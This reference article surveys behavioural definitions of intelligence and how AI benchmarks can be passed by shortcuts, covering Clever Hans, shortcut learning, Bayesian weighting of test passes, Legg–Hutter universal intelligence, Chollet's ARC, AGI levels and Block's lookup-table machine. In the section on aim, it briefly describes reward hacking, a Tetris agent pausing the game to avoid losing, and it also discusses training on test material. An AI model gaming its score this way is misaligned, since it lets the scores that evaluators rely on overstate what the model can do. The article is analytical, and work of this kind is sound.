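# Behavioural definitions of intelligence and the problem of shortcuts in AI evaluation

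## What a behavioural test of intelligence is supposed to certify

A behavioural test of intelligence gives a system tasks and scores what it does with them. Examples include school examinations, IQ tests, puzzle boxes for crows, and the benchmarks (fixed sets of scored problems) that AI developers use to compare their models. The examiner sees answers but wants to learn about an ability, such as reasoning. If a system answers correctly, what else, if anything, must be true before one can say that it has the ability?

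Some people reply that nothing else must be true. This reply fits a *behavioural definition* of intelligence, which refers only to what a system does and not to how it does it. In a much-quoted example, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Intelligent Behaviour*, by the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022), offers a less formal definition. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, appropriate in a variety of circumstances, and if it changes suitably when circumstances change, serves goals the system plausibly has, and reflects its past dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo wants a notion that favours no species or kind of mechanism, and also gives the practical reason that behaviour is relatively easy to observe and test. A *process-based definition* requires a certain kind of internal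 process, so a system could answer everything correctly and still lack intelligence.

Psychologists had to deal with the gap between answers and abilities long before computer scientists did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used *construct* for an attribute, such as anxiety or mathematical competence, that nobody observes directly but that testers assume is reflected in test performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. This evidence includes whether scores correlate with the things they should and not with others, and how people behave while taking the test. If most errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score is weak evidence of low mathematical competence. Cronbach and Meehl held that validity is a matter of degree, and that a tester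 can adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

AI researchers now describe tests in much the same terms as psychologists. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows from psychology two ways a test can go wrong: it can leave out part of the construct, or its score can depend on something irrelevant to the construct. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the model's general capabilities.

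### Clever Hans

The standard cautionary case is Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and seemed to add, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf investigated and excluded fraud and the familiar kinds of unconscious signal, but it did not show that Hans could count. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* quotes a newspaper interview in which Stumpf explained that the commission had finished its task once it had ruled out tricks and aids "of the traditional sort". Later retellings tend to overstate this finding and say that the investigators declared the horse's abilities genuine. One example is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at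 a 2025 machine-learning conference.

Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who did the further experiments, saw that a horse that can add does not need the questioner to know the sum. He therefore alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the total.

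| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Finding a given word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans, a horse, took his cues from tiny head movements that his questioners didn't know they were making. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and found that 89% of his answers were right when he could see the questioner, compared with 6% when he certainly could not. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. Pfungst reports that anyone who learned these signs could produce them deliberately and make the horse respond at will.

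Control experiments can also fail, as two of the tests on Hans show. In one, Hans got four of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper was standing there and knew those dates. In the other, an earlier set of blinders was too small, so nobody could tell in a third of the trials whether Hans had peeped. He answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials, and von Osten, who counted them as trials without sight, concluded that the horse needed no visual signs.

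### Performance, competence and shortcuts

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, the observed score, from *competence*, the underlying ability that people take the score to show. Hans had the performance without the competence. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes it as the difference between what a system does and what it knows. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the word "knows", which is awkward to apply to a machine, and defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions.

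Someone can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, or have the ability and still fail. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats and a well-prepared student who fails out of nerves. Language models can also fail despite having the ability. When asked directly which of two sentences is better English, a model may choose wrongly even when it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that comparing the probabilities often gave better results, so the direct question added a difficulty unrelated to grammar. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing unless someone has checked for such obstacles. This report is mostly about the opposite problem, in which a system passes a test without having the ability.

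*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave that danger the name machine-learning researchers now use, *shortcut learning*. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the test but fails where the intended rule would still work, and shortcut learning means learning such rules. The paper's toy example is a neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore get the right answer in at least three ways, by using shape, by using location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the experimenters broke the link between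 shape and location.

The fresh pictures could not have exposed the problem. Machine-learning researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, so every accidental regularity in one is also in the other. To tell the rules apart, they need a *distribution shift*, in which the system later meets different kinds of cases from those it was trained and first tested on. The training pictures also give no reason to favour shape over location. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, and people mostly never write down the expectation they bring to the test.

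### Three meanings of "doing the thing"

The objection that a system got the answers but was not really doing the thing can mean three different things. The rest of this reference treats them separately, as generalisation, mechanism and aim.

*Generalisation* means that the system keeps succeeding on new cases, but a claim that a system generalises means little unless it specifies the range of those cases. The horse Hans coped with new sums, new subjects and, more or less readily, some forty different people, but failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

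*Mechanism* means that the system succeeds by the intended kind of process. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story of rats that learned a maze by smelling the paint, though they appeared to be telling apart subtle shades of colour. How strictly to read "intended" is disputed. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it cannot handle sums outside the table. On their reading, any sufficiently general process counts as intended, and insisting on the human one is a prejudice.

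*Aim* means that the system is solving the task and not merely getting a high score. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but learned to pause the game before it lost. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting how success is scored. We can judge a system's aim by what it does when the task and the score require different actions, without assuming that it has wishes.

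A system can satisfy one of these and fail another:

- Pausing works in any game of Tetris that has a pause button. The trick generalises perfectly to new games, and it is still not playing Tetris.
- A student who has learned a history chapter by rote (Geirhos and colleagues call him Bob) answers the questions honestly, so there is nothing wrong with the aim. The process is recall where the teacher hoped for understanding. A multiple-choice paper may not show the difference, but an essay question probably would.
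- Someone who knows how to do long multiplication but has to do it without paper has the right mechanism and stops succeeding as the numbers grow.
- A capable student who copies the answer key has the ability too. The copied paper is simply no evidence of it.

In practice, claims about mechanism and generalisation depend on each other. No test covers all the cases that matter, and people usually expect a system to succeed on the rest because of what they believe about how it has succeeded so far. Aim is harder to fit into this account. A system that plays Tetris well and pauses the game only when it is about to lose would look faultless in every game it was winning.

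### What a pass is worth

A pass, then, is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose that a system is either a genuine solver or a shortcut-taker and that, before the test, each is equally likely. A genuine solver passes with probability 0.9, since even good students slip, and a shortcut-taker with probability 0.3. The system passes. Then

P(genuine | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

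So the pass has raised the probability of genuine ability from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose the developers train the system for this test, and the training raises a shortcut-taker's chance of passing to 0.8. The same pass now gives a probability of 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, barely above the original 0.5. The questions are the same, and a genuine solver does as well on them as before. The pass is weaker evidence only because a system without the ability is now more likely to pass, and a published score contains no information about how likely that is.

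The rule also explains why Hans's long run of successes was such weak evidence that he could read numerals. When the questioner knew the answer, a horse that read numerals and a horse that read the questioner's head movements would both be right nearly every time, so a thousand such trials could not distinguish them, but one trial with a questioner who didn't know the answer could. If a numeral-reading horse would still be right 90% of the time in such a trial, and a head-reading horse about 8% of the time, each wrong answer makes head-reading about nine times more likely relative to numeral-reading than it was before.

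Repeating a test helps only if the repetition is independent. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, passes on two independent tests would raise the probability to 0.9. If the shortcut that got the system through one test is sure to get it through the other, the second pass adds no evidence. A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training data can have this problem however large it is, because a shortcut learned from the training data can keep working throughout the test.

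The result also depends on the starting probability, which varies with people's temperament as much as with their evidence. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's canon, a maxim from animal psychology, and recommend crediting a system with a high-level ability only where shortcut learning cannot adequately explain the result. This amounts to a low starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.43 after the same pass on a test the system was not trained for.

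These figures are illustrative. Real systems mix sound rules with shortcuts, and "genuine" must be defined in one of the three senses above before anyone can assign it a probability.

### Goodhart's law

The fall from 0.75 to 0.53 is a small example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Teachers know the problem as coaching. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, sensibly distinguish two effects of coaching that raises a pupil's test score. If it also improves the pupil's intellectual work in school, the score should have risen. If it improves only the test-taking, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning.

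Given that distinction, developers can fairly argue that training aimed at a test can also produce the ability. Suppose it turned enough shortcut-takers into genuine solvers to raise the starting probability from 0.5 to 0.7. A pass would then leave the probability at about 0.72, even with the shortcut-taker's chance of passing at 0.8. Whether training did this is an empirical question, and the score on the targeted test is poor evidence for answering it.

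People rely on behavioural measures of intelligence mostly because they are *legible*, meaning that outsiders can state, apply and check them without judgement calls. A buyer, regulator or rival can therefore compare two systems without trusting the people who built them. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements. By the 1950s, psychologists trusted the scale over the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for what had distorted the teachers' view. But developers can also apply a legible measure many thousands of times during training, keeping whatever raises the score. A teacher's overall impression is harder to optimise for, if only because teachers tire of making repeated judgements.

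### The main positions

Coelho Mollo's purely behavioural account has practical allies. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind defends grading AI systems by what they can do, while granting that how they do it is an important scientific question. Philosophers such as Ned Block disagree, holding that the wrong internal process can disqualify a system whose behaviour is faultless. Millière and Rathkopf hold that process matters because generality does, but that it need not resemble ours. Mitchell worries about transfer, since a machine with a human's score on an examination may not be able to do what a human with that score could do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, which would leave a test of it with nothing to certify. *Establishing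 Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces another view to the psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, that validity depends on the evidence and assumptions connecting a score to a particular interpretation and use. On this view, the same score might be good enough for choosing a coding assistant but inadequate for a claim about reasoning.

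## Formal definitions of intelligence and what they leave out

To score a system on how well it achieves goals in "a wide range of environments", someone must decide which environments count and how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made both decisions in a single equation. Researchers still refer to it. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as an increase in an agent's Legg–Hutter score, which is hypothetical because nobody can compute it. Later definitions are easier to apply, but the tests an examiner can run still don't fully capture the ability each definition describes, so a system can use shortcuts to pass them.

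### Universal intelligence

In this framework, an *agent* (such as a chess program or a person pressing buttons) and an *environment* take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count can notice and change its guess. The goal is always to collect reward, but what earns it differs between environments. Animal trainers also use rewards to teach tasks, since they cannot explain a task to a dog in words.

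The equation is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward. It contains the goal, because it determines what earns reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
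- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program must run on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
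- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights in Legg and Hutter's measure formalise Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit from preferring the simple rule, but only on average, because a sensible choice can turn out badly. They imagine a questioner who pays a player ten dollars for each yes, but will shoot the player for saying yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter call this dumb luck, but their measure does not record how a player came to choose. It accounts for luck by averaging over environments, since a player who misses obvious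 patterns will do badly in most simple ones.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose only three environments exist. In the left game, pressing the left button earns reward. In the switching game, pressing a different button from last time earns reward. The third is a board game, which takes a longer program to describe than the other two. One agent, the learner, tries different actions and repeats those that earned reward. The other, the specialist, plays the board game perfectly but is nearly useless at the other two games.

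| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Switching game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Board game | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325, and the specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/1024, or about 0.038. Legg and Hutter rank real systems the same way, placing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

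### What the weights cost

Nobody can compute Υ because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. Showing that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, some run for ever, and no general method can tell which is which. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason.

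The choice of reference machine causes a different problem. If one machine can run a program that simulates another, switching between them changes any complexity by at most the length of that program. A fixed number of bits is harmless for many purposes, but here it sits in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, on a machine with the board game more or less built in, describing that game might take one bit, the left game eight and the switching game nine. The specialist's score then rises to about 0.50 and the learner's falls to about 0.005, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

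Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and reasonably simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that this dependence makes Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", and that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with pure prediction, where a bad machine adds only a limited number of errors. No such guarantee can hold for AIXI, plausibly because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent that avoids an action may never find out that avoiding it was a mistake. Requiring the machine to be simple relative to some other machine does not help much, because somebody then has to choose the other machine.

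Simple environments also dominate the total. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. In the toy case, perfect play at the board game added less than 0.001 to the total. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain specialises in handling human senses. A high Υ implies competence in most simple environments and a fair number of complex ones, but it is little help in judging whether a system can do chemistry.

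Some critics have objected that the project is impossible because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which says that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem weights all problems equally and their measure does not. This is a good answer, but it relies on the same weights that favour simple environments and depend on the machine. Legg and Hutter also grant that a more general theorem might limit what computable agents can score, though they knew of none.

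### From every environment to a finite sample

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They leave out an agent's inner workings because the definition can then be simpler and apply to more kinds of system, and because, they argue, what matters in practice is how well something works. They say their measure of intelligence, Υ, already includes any effect understanding has on performance, and they are not sure how anyone would define understanding that had no such effect. They accept that an impossibly large table of stored answers could count as intelligent. Their definition also does not consider aim separately, since the agent's goal is the reward itself.

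If anyone could compute Υ, shortcuts would be a much smaller worry. Every shortcut fails somewhere, and Υ includes every computable environment where it fails, though failure in a complex environment might lower the score very little. In practice, an examiner can test an agent in only some of these environments. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to testing a sequence of digits for randomness. Statisticians run many checks for patterns, but a sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern that none of them can detect. If statisticians defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should keep the strong definition and admit that the tests fall short of it.

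Alexander proves that in any environment without randomness, an agent that replays a recording of another agent's actions, ignoring everything it sees, collects exactly the same reward as the original, however clever the original is. A similar trick works for any finite list of such environments. The copy stores what the original does after each history that comes up, and does nothing in all other cases. It matches the original on the whole list but is helpless outside it. Universal intelligence therefore becomes open to this shortcut when an examiner replaces all environments with a sample that the developer can find out about.

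An examiner can guard against recordings by choosing the sample at random after they are made. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a working test of this kind, which runs agents on programs drawn at random from a simple reference machine. The agents the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, but the researchers concede that no experiment could confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They had tried only one reference machine, though they found it somewhat reassuring that the first one they picked gave sensible results.

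Even when test environments are sampled at random, a developer who has the program that generates them can generate millions more and train an agent on them. Under Legg and Hutter's definition this is legitimate, because an agent that collects high reward across that distribution is intelligent regardless of how it acquired the ability.

### Chollet's charge that developers buy skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that such definitions should not ignore how an ability was acquired. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in the knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. If a programmer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the intelligence displayed is the programmer's. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet describes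 a table that stores situations with good responses and, when it meets a new situation, looks up the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could handle any video game, but more data would never improve its ability to deal with anything else.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet's more recent example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

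Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Slightly simplified in notation, his formula is

Intelligence = the average, over tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E).

- The *scope* is the range of tasks under consideration. Chollet thinks that intelligence makes sense only relative to a scope, and proposes the tasks that matter to humans.
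- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it, which Chollet says is subjective.
- C is a *curriculum*, meaning a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula, so a system that only sometimes learns the task scores lower.
- P stands for *priors*, the share of the task's solution that the system contains before training starts.
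- E stands for *experience*, the share that training supplies. It includes only information that is relevant and still new to the system, so repeating a lesson that a fast learner has already absorbed adds nothing.
- GD stands for *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

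These shares are ratios of program lengths. "The solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill when tested on new situations. Chollet measures how many bits are still needed to specify that program, given the other information.

His example of generalisation difficulty uses labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. A very short program, "true if the number is above zero", fits both points but fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. "Above zero" is a shortcut, like the location rule in the pictures of stars and moons. If the shortest rule that fits the training cases also works on the test, the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero and adds nothing to a system's score.

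Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and two systems learn the task. The first starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 500 from training. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The second has 700 bits built in by its developers and gets 200 from training. Its difficulty can be at most 0.3, since only 300 bits are unknown to it at the start. If the difficulty is 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.22. Built-in knowledge thus lowers the score both by increasing the denominator and by reducing the numerator.

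Chollet defines priors and generalisation difficulty in terms of the system's programs and internal state before training, and experience in terms of its state at every step. An examiner could not work out these values by watching two systems perform after training, when they might behave identically. The examiner would need to know how the developers designed each system and what they trained it on. Chollet's definition is therefore not strictly behavioural, since two systems that do the same things can differ in intelligence. It is not process-based in the usual sense either, because it allows any internal process that learns efficiently.

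Even with full access, an examiner could not calculate the terms, because they are Kolmogorov complexities (Chollet calls them algorithmic complexities). He admits that quantifying prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on a shared scope and at a fixed level of skill, to see which needs less experience.

### How the ARC tasks try to hold the terms fixed

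Chollet built a test along these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task gives a few example pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, with an input and the correct output in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Rules include completing a symmetrical pattern, extending a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle, and picking out the object that appears most often. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. The test-taker must construct the whole output grid, including its size, and gets three attempts at each one. Every cell has to be right, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

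The original set had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, of which Chollet kept 200 private. The design deals with each term of the definition by trying to make it roughly equal for everyone:

- *Priors.* The tasks should need only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from very early in life: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. They involve no language and no pictures of real things.
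- *Experience.* Everyone sees the same few examples of each task, and Chollet wanted tasks for which developers could not easily generate more.
- *Generalisation difficulty.* Every evaluation task is different from the training tasks, and neither the system nor its developers should have seen it. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because a developer might work out the program behind automatically generated ones.
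- *Scope.* The tasks are ones that people can do. Each was solvable by at least one of three people with high IQs who did not confer.

These are assumptions about the test-taker, and the score does not show whether they hold. Three examples per task limit what a system can learn during the test, but not what it learned before. A developer could write thousands of puzzles about symmetry and bouncing lines and train a system on them, and that system could get the same score as one without this training. A private evaluation set hides the answers but not the style of the questions. Chollet's definition requires the examiner to measure priors and experience, but in ARC the examiner assumes that they are equal, which leaves room for shortcuts.

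Chollet acknowledged many of these problems. He wrote that ARC did not quantify generalisation difficulty, that its validity had not been established, that its 1,000 tasks might overlap in concept, and that it might be open to shortcuts. He planned public competitions partly to test for shortcuts, because he expected competitors to find any quickly. The test, now called ARC-AGI, has since been revised in response to the results.

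### Levels of AGI

Other researchers went back to describing what a system can do, but used more familiar tasks than Legg and Hutter's abstract environments. They were defining *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The best-known scheme comes from a Google DeepMind group that included Legg. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each rank can apply to one narrow task, such as chess, or to most non-physical tasks. In 2023 the group rated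 ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

The first of Morris and colleagues' six principles is to focus on capabilities and not processes. They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for the machine's effects on the world. They also note that scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness, so a definition that required it would be impractical. Modern language models work well without learning as people do, which suggests to them that AGI doesn't require brain-like processes.

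Some of these reasons could stop applying. In a footnote to the principle, Morris and colleagues say that *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to identify the computations inside a trained network, may one day make process-oriented measures possible, and that these may be relevant to future definitions of AGI. This suggests that they left processes out partly because processes are hard to measure. They do not address the argument that capabilities matter more for impact in the footnote.

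Morris and colleagues did not supply a test with their scheme. They leave open which tasks make up generality and what proportion of them a system must pass, though they expect that proportion to be very high. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, gives the scheme only partial credit for testability because a test exists in principle but nobody has specified how to carry it out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the scheme's levels with a framework for assessing separate cognitive abilities, on the grounds that it remains unclear how far AI systems are from matching human abilities.

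Since nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. If a system passes most of them, they would assume for practical purposes that it has the level of generality being tested, because any undiscovered failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter.

That assumption can leave room for shortcuts. It is reasonable if the tasks are roughly a fair sample of what people will want from the system and the system has had no special preparation for them. A developer who trains on the published tasks undermines both conditions, and the remaining failures may then be on ordinary tasks that no tester happened to try. New tasks help if they differ enough from the old ones. The group's insistence on testing whether a system can learn new skills also helps, because it adds part of Chollet's idea,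 though without his accounting for priors and experience.

Morris and colleagues think that failure is simpler to interpret, and that we can show a system is not an AGI just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. This inference is a little hasty, as the example of grammar judgements showed.

### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of abilities that the levels lack. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

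| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

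Hendrycks and colleagues define each ability by what a system can do, whatever the mechanism behind it. They argue that this replaces a vague and shifting idea with concrete measurements that anyone can make. They still worry about how systems get their results, and warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness and so gives a brittle illusion of generality. A model that cannot store new memories can seem to remember a project if someone pastes all of it into the prompt each time. This takes a lot of computation, and in their view it breaks down on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, a model that often misremembers facts can look reliable when it has a search engine.

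Hendrycks and colleagues object to these contortions because they expect them to fail, whereas Legg and Hutter would presumably accept one that worked in every environment. This expectation is about generalisation, but it comes from looking at how the system does the task, which also shows why the total score can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

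Psychologists worked out which questions draw on which abilities by studying how people's scores vary together. A machine may answer the same questions in a different way, so a question that measures reasoning in a person might measure recall in a model. Legg and Hutter made this objection in 2007 to an earlier plan to give machines human IQ tests. Such tests assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume of a person or even an ape, but not of a computer.

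Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very close to the test. This is a form of *contamination*, the presence of test items or near copies in the training data. To guard against it, evaluators should rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish solving a dataset from solving a task, and usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. Their definition therefore specifies tasks and lets evaluators use the best tests available at the time.

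That freedom makes the test harder to train for, but it also makes the results somewhat harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could give the same system different AGI scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable.

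## Thought experiments about right answers from the wrong process

A system can qualify as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, or reach a high level of AGI, purely by its results. The best-known argument that results are not enough comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation about anything, but that he considered completely unintelligent. Nobody could build this machine, but it is a useful example because it never gives a bad answer during the test, so any fault must lie in its mechanism.

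### Block's machine

Block started from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. But judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

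Block therefore strengthened the behavioural definition before attacking it. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. He required sensible replies to anything the questioner might have typed, so that a machine could not pass just because the questions were easy. He required only the capacity to reply, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may prefer to act stupid. On this stronger definition, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason at all, not a degree of cleverness.

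Block's machine relies on the number of possible hour-long conversations being finite, since a person can type only so much in an hour. A large, well-funded team of programmers lists all the ones in which one party's remarks are always sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner then types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C. In another version, the programmers store the replies as a tree, with a new branch for each thing the questioner might say next.

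The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the repaired definition is right, anything that can reply sensibly throughout every possible conversation of the test's length is intelligent.
2. For any fixed length the number of conversations is finite, so a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every one of them is logically possible.
3. This machine can reply sensibly throughout.
4. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", and the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers.
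5. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

In 1956, the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy observed that a machine with a dictionary of responses to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what people ordinarily call thinking. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes the passage. Block later worked out this argument in detail and answered a long list of objections.

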